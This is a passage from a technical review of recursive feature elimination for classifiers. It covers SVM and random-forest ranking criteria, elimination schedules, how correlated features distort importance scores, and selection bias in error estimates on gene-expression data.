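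The correlation filter was no better than guessing, while most of the SVM criteria usually found the relevant pair once they had 50 examples. The span bound failed because it depends closely on the coefficients, which are wrong after a deletion. When Rakotomamonjy retrained the SVM for every candidate deletion, the span bound's error with 50 examples fell to 11.3 per cent. The same retraining improved results for the length of $w$ with 100 examples but worsened them with 30. He suspects overfitting but says the cause is unclear.

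The error bounds were less reliable than the length of $w$. On a linear problem with 202 features and 50 training examples, the derivative of the radius/margin bound gave an error of 46.8 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for ordinary RFE. On lymphoma data with 4,026 genes, the derivative of the span bound did best, with an error of 5.6 per cent using 250 genes. The derivative of the length of $w$ gave 6.7 per cent with the same number of genes, a small difference given the standard deviation of about four points across random splits. Rakotomamonjy concluded that the derivative of the length of $w$ was the most consistent criterion.

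### Elimination with a random forest

A random forest has neither weights nor a margin, so RFE ranks its features by permutation importance. The forest trains each tree on a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, which leaves about a third of the examples out. These "out-of-bag" examples act as held-out data for that tree. If $R(f_m, D)$ is the error of tree $m$ on a set of examples $D$, the importance of feature $j$ over $M$ trees is

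$$\hat{I}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[R(f_m, \bar{D}_m^{\,j}) - R(f_m, \bar{D}_m)\Big],$$

where $\bar{D}_m$ contains the out-of-bag examples of tree $m$ and $\bar{D}_m^{\,j}$ contains the same examples with the values of feature $j$ shuffled. RFE removes the feature with the lowest importance, grows a new forest on the rest, and computes the importances again.

*Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* (Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés, 2006) recommends random forests for gene data because they perform well even when most features are noise and can handle more than two classes. The permutation criterion works for any other classifier too, since it needs only predictions, but classifiers without out-of-bag examples need a separate held-out set.

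### Small weights and the margin

Aksu and her co-authors also object to the original linear version of RFE. The purpose of an SVM is to maximise the margin, and they argue that removing the smallest weight doesn't necessarily preserve it. The distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which is half the width of the margin, is

$$\gamma = \min_k \frac{y_k D(x_k)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

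Deleting a feature changes both the numerator and the denominator. The squared weight measures only the change in the denominator.

Removing the feature with the smallest weight can discard the more useful one, as a small invented dataset shows. Three spam emails have the feature values (1, 7), (17, −1) and (4, 16), and three legitimate emails have the same values with the signs reversed. Both features have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, so they are already on the same scale. The linear SVM gives them weights of 1/15 and 2/15. RFE therefore removes the first feature, even though it separates all six emails by itself. No threshold on the second feature separates the classes, because one legitimate email has the value 1, which lies between the spam values −1 and 7.

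Margin-based elimination therefore removes the feature $m$ whose deletion leaves the largest margin:

$$\max_m \min_k \frac{y_k D(x_k) - y_k w_m x_{km}}{\sqrt{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_m^2}}.$$

In the example, this removes the second feature. The program trains the SVM once and then updates each example's score by subtraction. It considers only features whose deletion leaves every training example on the correct side, and stops when no such features remain. An optional step after each removal rescales the remaining weights together and shifts the constant $b$, which widens the margin with almost no extra computation.

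Aksu and colleagues report the gains as curves. On a dataset of national flags, with 68 features and 20 training examples, their method gave wider margins than RFE and a lower test error overall, averaged over 21 runs. On hepatitis data with 15 training examples, the optional step widened the margin further but improved accuracy only modestly. Because the training sets are very small and Aksu and colleagues describe RFE as a lightweight method that need not retrain after every removal, the results do not show whether the margin criterion would beat RFE with full retraining, which corrects the weights as features are removed. A wide margin can also depend on a few unusual examples. In the invented dataset, the first feature separates the classes by a gap of only 2 on a scale from −17 to 17.

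### How the regularisation constant changes the ranking

In a soft-margin SVM, a constant $C$ sets how heavily training penalises violations of the margin. A large $C$ enforces a hard margin, while a small $C$ tolerates violations and caps every coefficient $\alpha_k$ at $C$, which limits the influence of any single example. Early work on RFE used a large $C$, whose exact value made little difference. Huang and Kecman (2005) showed in *Gene extraction for cancer diagnosis by support vector machines* that small values can change both the error and which genes RFE keeps.

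Huang and Kecman began with two features, only one of which could separate the classes perfectly. Both got the same weight with $C = 10{,}000$, but with $C = 0.025$ the separating feature's weight was 73 times larger than the other's. They then ran RFE on the colon cancer data, ranking the genes on a random half of the samples and testing on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 splits. The lowest error was 11.2 per cent, with $C = 0.005$. Ambroise and McLachlan's earlier study had reported 17.5 per cent, but Huang and Kecman could not determine which value of $C$ it used. On lymphoma data, the lowest error was about 2 per cent whatever the value of $C$.

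Part of the improvement on the colon data came from better regularisation rather than a better choice of genes. With $C = 0.005$, the error was already low with all 2,000 genes. Gene selection helped more with $C = 0.01$, where it reduced the error from about 15 per cent to 11.9 per cent with 26 genes. The lowest errors are somewhat optimistic because they were picked from test curves.

The published top-ten lists for $C = 0.005$ and $C = 0.01$ share nine genes, but only the first gene has the same rank in both. That gene codes for a smooth muscle protein, and the lists also include genes for desmin and tropomyosin, two other muscle proteins. Guyon and colleagues' hard-margin SVM had ranked its highest smooth muscle gene only 41st, apparently because borderline samples with unusual muscle content strongly influenced the ranking. A small $C$ limits that influence, which would explain why muscle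 genes are at the top again.

Different preprocessing could also contribute, since Huang and Kecman standardised each sample rather than each gene, but the top ten at $C = 0.005$ still contained three smooth muscle genes when they standardised the genes as well. Six of the top ten genes for $C = 0.01$ also ranked in the combined top ten of eight other selection methods. Huang and Kecman take this agreement as a sign of relevance, but the methods may agree only because they all detect the same difference in tissue. A lower test error does not rule this out, because the test samples have the same mix of tissue.

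### Cutting the cost of the loop

Ding and Wilkins (2006), in *Improving the Performance of SVM-RFE to Select Genes in Microarray Data*, timed RFE on leukaemia data with 12,625 genes from 246 patients. Standard RFE, which removes one gene at a time, took 58 hours. They compared it with two schedules that remove many genes at first and fewer later:

- The square-root schedule removes $\sqrt{S}$ features when $S$ remain, which takes about $2\sqrt{p}$ training runs, or roughly 225 for this dataset. It finished in one hour.
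- The annealing schedule removes half the features in the first round, a third of the remainder in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. About $p/(i+1)$ features remain after round $i$. It finished in 26 minutes.

All three methods classified 98 to 100 per cent of the test samples correctly, and standard RFE and annealing shared 187 of their top 200 genes. They shared 182 of 200 on the lung cancer data and 47 of 50 on the colon data. Each dataset had only one split into training and test samples because standard RFE was too slow to repeat, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

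A fixed schedule removes the same number of features regardless of their weights. Furlanello, Serafini and colleagues (2003), in *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias for the predictive classification of microarray*, proposed E-RFE, which adapts the number to the distribution of the weights. The program sorts the weights into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when most weights fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. In the first rounds, thousands of genes have weights near zero, so entropy is low and the program can discard many genes at once. As the remaining weights become more equal, entropy rises and the program removes fewer genes per round. Furlanello and colleagues report that E-RFE was about 100 times faster than standard RFE, with no significant loss of accuracy.

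Running a filter before RFE also saves time. Xia and Yang (2023), in *A model-free feature selection technique*, combine a filter with forest-based RFE. For classification, their filter scores each feature by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its values in different classes. It keeps about $n/\log n$ features for $n$ examples (22 for 100 examples), and RFE ranks only those.

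They tested the combination on simulated regression problems with 100 examples. In one problem, 5 of 500 features were relevant. The filtered version kept 9 features on average, including 72 per cent of the relevant ones. Forest-based RFE without the filter kept 286, including 95 per cent of the relevant ones. The filtered version is much more selective partly because it can never keep more than 22 features. With 2,000 features, Xia and Yang could not run the unfiltered version.

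The filter also reintroduces the weakness of scoring features separately. Each exclusive-or switch has the same distribution in spam as in legitimate mail, so the filter scores both switches near zero and may discard them before RFE starts. Xia and Yang's proof that their method finds the right features assumes that every relevant feature scores higher than the features the filter discards.

### Choosing where to stop

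Cross-validated RFE chooses how many features to keep from an elimination curve averaged over several splits of the training data:

1. Divide the training data into $k$ equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole elimination on the others, recording the error on the held-out fold at each number of features.
3. Repeat this for every fold and average the errors at each number of features.
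4. Choose the number with the lowest average error.
5. Run RFE again on all the training data and stop at that number.

Different folds can select different features, so the curve estimates how well RFE performs at a given subset size, not the quality of a particular subset. The lowest point on the curve is an optimistic estimate of the final error, so that error should be measured on separate test data. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With ten folds, it runs the elimination 11 times, so ranking 2,000 genes by removing one at a time takes 22,000 training runs.

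Rakotomamonjy found that held-out error worked better than two stopping rules that need less computation on his problem with two relevant features. The first rule chose the number of features with the lowest error bound and performed poorly because the bound was too loose. The second stopped when the score of the next feature to be removed rose above a threshold, and it would have kept about ten features with the threshold he illustrated.

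If the error curve is nearly flat, chance can decide where its lowest point falls. This may be why unfiltered RFE kept 286 of 500 features in Xia and Yang's simulation, because their procedure selects the best-performing subset, however small its advantage. A common remedy is to take the smallest subset whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

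Greedy forward selection fails on the exclusive-or problem. Neither input alone improves on guessing, so a search that requires an improvement at each step stops immediately, as Kohavi and John's search did on some of their artificial datasets.

A search that continues anyway has to choose features at random. With 48 irrelevant features alongside the two switches, it would add an average of 16 irrelevant features before the first switch. It would then add the second switch, because that makes the classifier perfect, but the irrelevant features would stay in the final subset.

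Backward elimination starts with both switches present. If the classifier has learned the rule, deleting either switch greatly changes the kernel criterion, as in the three-switch example, so RFE removes the irrelevant features first. Learning the rule requires a suitable non-linear classifier and enough data to find it among the irrelevant features. On Rakotomamonjy's non-linear problem, every criterion gave an error of at least 48 per cent with 10 training examples. A random forest can also do poorly on exclusive-or, because each tree is built one split at a time and neither switch looks useful for the first split.

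When relevant features are useful individually, forward search can do as well or better. Xia and Yang compared their filtered RFE with a forward method on five simulated problems, none of them an exclusive-or. They scored each method by averaging the proportion of relevant features kept and the proportion of irrelevant features removed. With 2,000 features, the forward method scored higher on three problems, for example 0.92 against 0.87 on the problem with five relevant features. But it kept between 47 and 78 features on average, while filtered RFE kept between 7 and 12, so its higher scores on those three problems came from missing fewer relevant features.

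## How correlated features distort the ranking

Backward elimination scores each feature in the presence of all the others. When several features carry the same information, the classifier can spread its weight across them, so each gets a low score even if the information they share is the most useful in the data. Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) named this effect correlation bias. They observed that highly informative features with correlated neighbours can score below less informative features, and that the scores depend on the size of the correlated group.

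The name is slightly misleading. In statistics, a biased estimate is systematically wrong about the quantity it estimates, but these scores can accurately measure how much the classifier uses each feature. It is a mistake to read them as measures of how informative each feature is, and collecting more data doesn't correct them.

### How the score falls as the group grows

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived the size of the effect for permutation importance. They start from an additive model, in which the outcome is a sum of separate functions of the features plus noise:

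$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \varepsilon.$$

The noise averages zero whatever the values of the features. Shuffling feature $j$ replaces $f_j(X_j)$ with the value from an unrelated example. The average squared difference between two unrelated values is twice their variance, so the permutation importance is

$$I_j = 2\,\mathrm{var}\big(f_j(X_j)\big).$$

Correlations don't appear in this formula, so correlated features lower each other's scores only by changing $f_j$, the part of the prediction that the model assigns to each one. Shuffling one of these features does little damage because its weight was already small. Gregorutti and his co-authors instead attribute the low scores to the other feature, which still supplies similar information, but a trained model can't shift weight to that feature when the first is shuffled.

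To find the weights, they assume that the features and the outcome follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, which makes the best predictor linear. Suppose there are $p$ features with a variance of 1. Each has a correlation of $c$ with every other feature and a covariance of $t$ with the outcome. By symmetry, all the least-squares weights have the same value $w$, which satisfies

$$w + (p-1)\,c\,w = t.$$

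Solving for $w$ and doubling its square gives the importance of each feature:

$$I_j = 2\left(\frac{t}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2.$$

With $t = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$, the scores fall quickly as the group grows. The last column shows how much the whole group reduces mean squared error.

| Features in the group | Score of each feature | Sum of the scores | Variance explained by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
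| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.23 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.538 |

Ten correlated features together explain slightly more than one does, but each scores about 1 per cent of what it would score alone. Adding up the scores doesn't fix this, because splitting the weight among $p$ features divides each squared weight by roughly $p^2$, so the sum still falls roughly in proportion to $1/p$.

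Gregorutti and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, using random forests of 1,000 trees. They varied the correlation between two features from 0 to 1, then varied the size of the correlated group from 2 to 62 at a correlation of 0.5. The average permutation scores followed the formula in both cases. The simulations were necessary because nobody had proved that a forest's permutation scores converge to the theoretical values when features are correlated.

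The formula also applies to RFE's original criterion when the classifier uses least squares, because the importance is twice the squared weight. An SVM splits weight similarly because its training penalises the sum of the squared weights. For a given total weight across $p$ identical features, that sum is smallest when the weight is divided equally. The lasso, a linear method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, instead tends to keep one feature from a correlated group at random and discard the others. The problem also occurs with non-linear kernels. *SVM-RFE*, a study of elimination with such kernels, reports that its methods had more difficulty identifying relevant features when those features were highly correlated.

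### Where the formula stops applying

The split is equal only when the features are equally informative. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, but their covariances with the outcome are 0.7 and 0.6. The least-squares weights are then 0.84 and −0.16, so the weaker feature gets a negative weight even though its association with the outcome is positive. The scores are 1.42 and 0.05, a 28-fold difference between features that differ only modestly in how informative they are.

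Negative correlations can raise scores instead. If two features each have a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome and a correlation of −0.9 with each other, each gets a weight of 2 and a score of 8, compared with a score of 0.08 for either one alone. These high scores are justified because the features cancel each other's noise and together explain 0.8 of the outcome's variance, while one alone explains only 0.04.

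The derivation doesn't apply when classification is measured by the number of mistakes, because shuffling a feature then matters only if it changes the predicted class. Gregorutti and colleagues recover the result $2\,\mathrm{var}(f_j)$ for an additive logistic model, which predicts the probability of a class, by measuring the change in log-odds instead of error. But they can't express that quantity in terms of the correlations, and they consider it less relevant to classification because it counts changes that don't alter any label. The case for correlation bias in classifiers therefore depends more on simulations, which is why four of their five experiments are classification problems.

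### Equal twins that finish first and sixth

A small example from the same paper shows what RFE does with correlated features. Two features, the "twins," each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome, and several others are irrelevant. The outcome has a variance of 2. Gregorutti and colleagues call 0.7 and 0.6 correlations, but they must be covariances, because otherwise the features would explain more variance than the outcome has.

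| Feature | Score in the full model | Score after one twin is gone | Static rank | RFE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving twin | 0.27 | 0.98 | 5 or 6 | 1 |
| Other twin | 0.27 | – | 5 or 6 | 6 |
| Each independent feature | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

A static ranking puts both twins below the independent features, although either twin alone is a better predictor than any independent feature. RFE discards the irrelevant features and then removes one twin. After retraining, the remaining twin has the weight that the two had shared, its score rises from 0.27 to 0.98, and RFE keeps it until the end.

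RFE's order is better for building a small classifier. With four features, the static ranking keeps only independent ones and has a mean squared error of 0.56, while RFE keeps one twin and three independent features and has an error of 0.43. With one feature, the static ranking's error is 1.64 and RFE's is 1.51.

RFE's order is a misleading description of the full model, which gives both twins the same weight. Chance differences in the training data determine which twin ranks first and which ranks sixth. The sixth-place rank does correctly show that the feature is redundant, because removing one twin from the full model and retraining raises the error by only 0.026. Removing both raises it by 0.516, compared with 0.36 for removing an independent feature.

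An analyst can detect pairs of correlated features by recording the scores at every step, since the order of removal alone doesn't reveal them. If a feature's score jumps when another feature is removed, the two probably shared information.

### Recursive and static elimination compared

Static elimination with a random forest also trains a new forest at each subset size, but it removes features in the order ranked by the first forest. Several published methods work this way, including the one by Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés. Svetnik and colleagues compared static and recursive elimination on a real dataset and found that the static version did better. Gregorutti and colleagues questioned this conclusion because a feature's score depends on which correlated features remain, and they ran five simulations with 100 repetitions each.

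The table gives the average test error with five features, measured as the share of misclassified examples in the first four experiments and as the mean squared error in the fifth.

| Experiment | Relevant and irrelevant features | RFE | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 relevant features with small correlations, 194 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 2 | Two relevant groups of 100, one irrelevant group of 50 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
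| 3 | Four groups of 15, 10 independent features, 430 irrelevant | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 20 groups of 40, with one relevant feature in each | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| 5 | Four groups of 5, two groups of 15, 50 irrelevant | 0.681 | 0.778 |

Experiment 2 is based on a simulation by Toloşi and Lengauer and imitates genomic data, with 100 examples and 250 features. It has two groups of relevant features, one more informative than the other. The static ranking and RFE reached almost the same minimum error, about 0.098, but the static ranking needed around 60 features and RFE needed fewer than 20.

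In experiment 3, the static ranking tended to select independent features before those in one of the correlated groups, although the correlated features were more informative. In experiment 5, all the relevant features were equally informative. Each had a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with the other features in its group. According to the formula, a feature in a group of 5 scores nearly nine times as high as one in a group of 15, so the static ranking favoured the small groups and took too few features from the large ones.

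In experiment 1, RFE did better than the static ranking only on very small subsets. With two features, the average validation error was 0.042 for RFE and 0.23 for the static ranking, but with five features the static ranking had a slightly lower error. Experiment 4 was difficult for both methods because the relevant feature in each group didn't reliably score higher than its 39 neighbours. These two experiments contradict the paper's conclusion that recursive elimination always gives lower errors for small subsets. When the analyst can choose a subset of any size, the two methods' errors differ by less than 0.01 in all five experiments.

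The largest difference between RFE and the static ranking came from real satellite images. The Landsat dataset has 4,435 training examples, each describing a pixel and its eight neighbours in four spectral bands, which gives 36 features. The task is to identify the type of land in the central pixel. With five features, the validation error was 0.13 for RFE and 0.48 for the static ranking. One band's nine measurements are highly correlated, and in 100 runs the static ranking never placed any of them in its top ten features. RFE put that band's measurement of the central pixel in the top ten in 54 runs.

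### Losing a whole group

Gregorutti and colleagues suggest saving time by using a static ranking early on and rescoring the features only near the end. Guyon and colleagues recommended something similar when they removed genes in chunks at first. But removing features in chunks early on can eliminate every member of a correlated group before any member's score can rise.

Suppose the pair of twins becomes a group of ten, with the same correlations and covariances, alongside the four independent features. Each group member scores 0.012 and each independent feature scores 0.72. If RFE removes half of the 14 features, all seven come from the group. The remaining three now score 0.125 each, still well below 0.72, so if RFE removes three more features, it eliminates the group. The final four features explain 1.44 of the variance. Removing features one at a time would have kept one group member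 and three independent features, which explain 1.57.

A gentler schedule doesn't necessarily help. The square-root schedule, rounding down at each step, reduces the set from 14 features to 11, then 8, then 6, leaving two members of the group. The next step removes two features, both from the group.

Yan and Zhang (2015) addressed this problem with correlation bias reduction. Kutt, Burdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Prognostic Biomarker Candidates Associated With Melanoma Using High-Dimensional Genomic Data*, describe it as an extra step in RFE. If elimination may have removed a whole group of correlated features, the program puts one of them back. In the example above, the restored feature would score 0.98 after retraining and rank first.

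The extra step requires the correlations between features and a definition of "highly correlated". It does not change how RFE scores the features, so one twin would still finish first and the other sixth. It mainly makes removal in chunks safer. *Comparison of five supervised feature selection algorithms leading to top features* claims that ordinary SVM-RFE cannot handle highly correlated features at all, which is too strong because removing features one at a time already keeps one twin in the example.

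The evidence for better accuracy comes mainly from the method's developers. In *Feature Selection and Analysis on Correlated Breath Data*, Zhang, Guo and Yan (2017) tested it on one synthetic dataset and two sets of sensor measurements of human breath, and they report higher classification accuracy than with the original SVM-RFE and other common methods. The method suits breath sensor data because a program can extract many similar features from the same sensor response. Yan's (2015) software, *Feature selection with SVM-RFE*, supports linear and Gaussian kernels.

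Kutt and colleagues used correlation bias reduction on about 19,000 gene measurements from 49 melanoma cell lines. They combined the 500 genes it ranked highest with 500 from a filter, then searched the combined set for small subsets. Fifteen genes were enough to classify the cell lines almost perfectly. They didn't run the same procedure without the correction, so this result doesn't show that it helped. They had also defined the classes by clustering the same gene measurements, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

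### Ranking groups of features

Another remedy is to group correlated features before ranking them. The analyst puts features correlated above a threshold into the same group and replaces each group with its average or one representative. RFE then ranks the replacements. In the twin example, the average of the twins explains 0.516 of the variance and scores 1.03 after standardisation, so it ranks above the independent features from the start. If two features have a strong negative correlation, the analyst has to reverse the sign of one before averaging, or they will cancel out.

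Grouping correlated features takes little computation compared with retraining. For the 7,129 leukaemia genes, it requires about 25 million correlations, which are quick to compute. But grouping assumes that correlated features are substitutes, which can be badly wrong. In the earlier suppressor example, the number of links and the length of an email have a correlation of 0.6 and together explain 0.5625 of the variance. Their average explains only 0.1125, less than the 0.36 that links explain alone. A correlation threshold of 0.6 or lower would have grouped them and lost most of their information.

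Analysts can avoid this loss by keeping all the features in the classifier and scoring each group as a unit. They can shuffle a group's features together, so that each example receives another example's values for the whole group and the relationships within the group stay intact. The twins then score 1.03 as a pair, compared with 0.72 for an independent feature. Analysts can also remove the whole group and retrain the classifier, which gives scores of 0.516 for the twins and 0.36 for the independent feature.

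Group scores depend on how the analyst groups the features. If the four independent features formed a group, shuffling them together would give a score of 2.88, far above that of the twins. A large group may rank high only because it contains many moderately useful features. The ranking also doesn't order the features within a group, so an analyst who needs to know whether the classifier uses "george" or "650" has to examine those features separately.

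### Recursive cluster elimination

Yousef, Jung and colleagues, in *Recursive Cluster Elimination (RCE) for classification and feature selection from gene expression*, built grouping into the elimination loop. In their main experiments, they used a statistical test on the training data to select 300 genes, then repeated these steps:

1. Divide the genes into clusters with similar expression patterns, starting with 100 clusters.
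2. Train a linear SVM on each cluster alone and measure its accuracy by cross-validation within the training data.
3. Remove the 10 per cent of clusters with the lowest accuracy.
4. Pool the remaining genes and divide them again into a smaller number of clusters.

The process stops at two clusters. The program scores each cluster on the joint accuracy of its genes, so a gene no longer ranks lower just because others resemble it. Forming new clusters in every round also lets the program correct some poor groupings.

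Yousef and colleagues compared the method with SVM-RFE on six cancer datasets. The table shows the accuracy with about 8 to 12 genes. CTCL is a lymphoma of the skin.

| Dataset | Samples | Cluster elimination | SVM-RFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 72 | 99% | 96% |
| CTCL I | 30 | 100% | 89% |
| CTCL II | 82 | 91% | 84% |
| Head and neck or lung tumour I | 28 | 100% | 92% |
| Head and neck or lung tumour II | 52 | 100% | 98% |
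| Prostate | 102 | 87% | 93% |

Cluster elimination did better on five of the six datasets, but some of these are very small. In the tumour dataset with 28 samples, a difference of 8 percentage points is about two patients. With around 100 genes, the methods tied on the leukaemia and CTCL I data, and SVM-RFE was one point ahead on the prostate data. Cluster elimination was still 2 to 10 points ahead on the other three.

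The method is also much slower than SVM-RFE. Its cross-validation uses three folds and five repetitions, so scoring 100 clusters in the first round takes 1,500 training runs, while SVM-RFE needs one. On the smaller tumour dataset, a full evaluation took about nine hours, compared with four minutes for SVM-RFE. Part of this difference comes from the software, since the method was written in MATLAB and SVM-RFE used a C package.

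The analyst must choose the initial and final numbers of clusters, and each gene can belong to only one cluster at a time. Scoring each cluster alone also brings back a weakness of filters, because the program may remove two clusters that predict the label only together, as in an exclusive-or problem.

### Scores that account for correlation

Other remedies keep the features separate but change the score. In the twin example, four ways of scoring give different pictures.

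| Score | Each twin | Each independent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation importance | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Refit cost in the full model | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Refit cost with the other twin already removed | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation for random forests. Their method shuffles a feature's values only among examples with similar values of the correlated features, which avoids many of the impossible combinations that ordinary shuffling creates. For the twins, knowing one leaves only 19 per cent of the other's variance to shuffle, because $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The score falls from 0.27 to 0.05, which is twice the performance lost when the classifier is refit without the feature.

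Conditional permutation therefore makes each twin look even less important. It measures how much a feature adds to the others, so it could mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the information matters at all, even more than ordinary permutation could. It would still work as a criterion for RFE in this example, because the remaining twin's score rises to 0.98 when the other is removed. Gregorutti and colleagues report that the method performs well with a small number of features, but they consider it too computationally demanding for several hundred.

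The survey *Towards Data-Centric AI* (2025) describes another variant that combines the SVM's ranking with a criterion called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. This criterion favours features associated with the label and penalises those correlated with other features. It helps select a compact set, but the penalty further lowers the scores of correlated features. The survey also mentions a version that uses partial least squares to capture the joint contribution of correlated features by combining them into shared components.

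Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, take the approach in the last row of the table. To score a feature, they remove the features correlated with it, train one forest with the feature and another without it, and report the difference in accuracy. If the twin example were scored by squared error, each twin would get 0.49 and rank above the independent features. The scores can't be added up, though, because the twins' total of 0.98 is almost twice the increase in error from removing both.

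For classification, Zhou and colleagues measure the correlation between features within each class. Two features that both predict spam will be correlated across all emails just because both are higher in spam. Measuring spam and legitimate mail separately removes this source of correlation and leaves the relationships the label doesn't explain.

The experiments tested two ways of choosing which features to remove. The individual version finds a separate list of correlated features for each feature and trains two forests per feature. The clustering version divides all the features into groups, so it can reuse one forest for every feature in a group. This roughly halves the number of forests but forces each feature into a single group.

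The Seeds dataset, which has seven measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties, shows the disadvantage of clustering. A kernel's groove length is correlated with its area, perimeter and overall length. The clustering version grouped groove length with overall length only. Area and perimeter therefore stayed in the forest and kept the score for groove length low. The individual version removed all three correlated features and gave groove length a much higher score.

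Both versions can overestimate a feature's importance. Removing its correlated neighbours also removes any information that only they contain, and the feature may then get credit for partly replacing that information. Zhou and colleagues expect the error to be negligible if the remaining features still predict the label reasonably well. That condition may fail when most of the useful features are correlated with each other.

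Their tests used datasets with 6 to 16 features and no known correct ranking, so they checked the results against expert knowledge. In the heart disease data, an ordinary forest gave age a score near zero. The correction raised it, which they consider an improvement because age affects heart function. But age can be a real risk factor and still add little to a forest that already has measurements of maximum heart rate and the major blood vessels. They also prefer the individual version for resting blood pressure and the clustering version for fasting blood sugar, in each case because the higher score fits the medical literature. Simulated data with known relationships, like the data Gregorutti and colleagues used, would be a stronger test.

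## Selection bias and unstable rankings

Correlated features distort a ranking no matter how much data there is. With a small sample, the selected features also look more accurate than they are, and replacing a few examples can change the ranking.

### How test examples influence the ranking

Selection bias occurs when an analyst uses the same examples to rank the features and to test the resulting classifier. The biased procedure is easy to mistake for a sound one because it includes cross-validation:

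1. Run RFE on all the labelled examples and keep the top $k$ features.
2. Divide the examples into folds.
3. For each fold, train a classifier with those $k$ features on the other folds and test it on this one.
4. Average the errors.

The classifier never trains on the examples that test it, but RFE has already used their labels to choose the features. The correct procedure repeats the elimination for every fold:

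1. Divide the examples into folds before doing anything else.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, standardise the features, run RFE, and train a classifier with the top $k$.
3. Test that classifier on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for every fold and average the errors.
5. Run RFE on all the examples to get the final list.

Each fold can produce a different list, so the average error describes the whole process of ranking and training. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2018), in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*, point out that both procedures usually return the same final list and differ only in the accuracy reported with it. Of 17 recent papers on feature selection that they picked at random, six used the biased procedure and another four didn't give enough detail to tell.

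### Corrected error rates for the gene data

Ambroise and McLachlan measured the selection bias on the colon and leukaemia data that Guyon and colleagues had used. They split the 62 colon samples in half 50 times and each time ran SVM-RFE on one half. On that half, they estimated the error of the biased procedure with leave-one-out cross-validation and that of the correct procedure with ten-fold cross-validation. They measured the true error on the other half, which they had not used for the ranking.

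The true error on the colon data never fell below 17.5 per cent, whatever the number of genes. The correct procedure estimated this error closely, while the biased one gave much lower estimates. When Ambroise and McLachlan used all 62 samples, the biased estimate was still 10 to 15 percentage points too low. On the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate, it was 2 to 3 points too low. The zero error that Guyon and colleagues reported for two leukaemia genes was a biased estimate of this kind.

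In the curves corrected for selection bias, the error stayed about constant until about 64 genes remained, then rose sharply. RFE therefore let the classifier use far fewer genes but did not make it more accurate.

Some of the remaining error on the colon data may come from wrong labels, since earlier researchers had doubted the diagnosis of six samples. When those six were removed, the estimated bias almost disappeared. Ambroise and McLachlan put little weight on this result, because removing the samples that are hard to classify makes any classifier look good.

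The bias also affects methods other than RFE. With forward selection and a different linear classifier, three genes gave a biased error estimate of 6.5 per cent on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. Correcting for the bias raised these estimates to about 15 and 5 per cent.

Ambroise and McLachlan also tried the bootstrap, which trains each classifier on samples drawn at random with replacement and tests it on those left out. Each draw contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct samples, so the resulting error estimate is too high. The standard correction takes a weighted average of this estimate and the training error, with weights of 0.632 and 0.368, but it fails when the classifier overfits. On data with no signal and two equal classes, a training error of 0 and a left-out error of 50 per cent would give an estimate of 31.6 per cent. A later version, called .632+, puts more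 weight on the left-out error as overfitting grows, and would give the correct 50 per cent here. On the gene data, .632+ was about as good as ten-fold cross-validation, with more bias on the colon data but slightly smaller errors overall.

### Near-zero error from random labels

To show how large the bias can become, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the diagnoses among the colon samples so that no gene could predict them except by chance. They ran SVM-RFE on 20 of these shuffled datasets and averaged the results.

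| Genes kept | Biased leave-one-out error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Close to 0 | 40–45% |
| 8 | About 10% | 40–45% |

The corrected figures are what guessing would produce. A classifier that randomly labelled 40 in every 62 samples cancerous would be wrong 46 per cent of the time.

The biased error is low because there are so many genes. With 62 samples, the correlation between an unrelated gene and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Among 2,000 such genes, an average of two or three will have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4. RFE looks for combinations of genes, so chance fits are even more likely. The chosen genes fit the labels of all 62 samples, including the one that leave-one-out later sets aside, so the classifier usually gets that sample right even though the same genes would be useless for a new patient.

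### The biased procedure on 24 datasets

Kuncheva and Rodríguez tested the two procedures on 24 datasets with three filter methods and five classifiers, but they didn't test RFE. In each of ten runs, they selected features and trained classifiers on only ten examples per class, then measured the actual accuracy on the remaining examples. The table shows some results for ReliefF, a filter that compares each example with its nearest neighbours. The two actual accuracies for a dataset differ slightly because the procedures chose different numbers of features.

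| Dataset | Classes | Biased estimate | Actual | Correct procedure's estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 2 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 64.3% |
| Leukaemia | 2 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Madelon | 2 | 93.5% | 50.8% | 66.4% | 50.1% |
| USPS | 10 | 72.6% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 71.9% |

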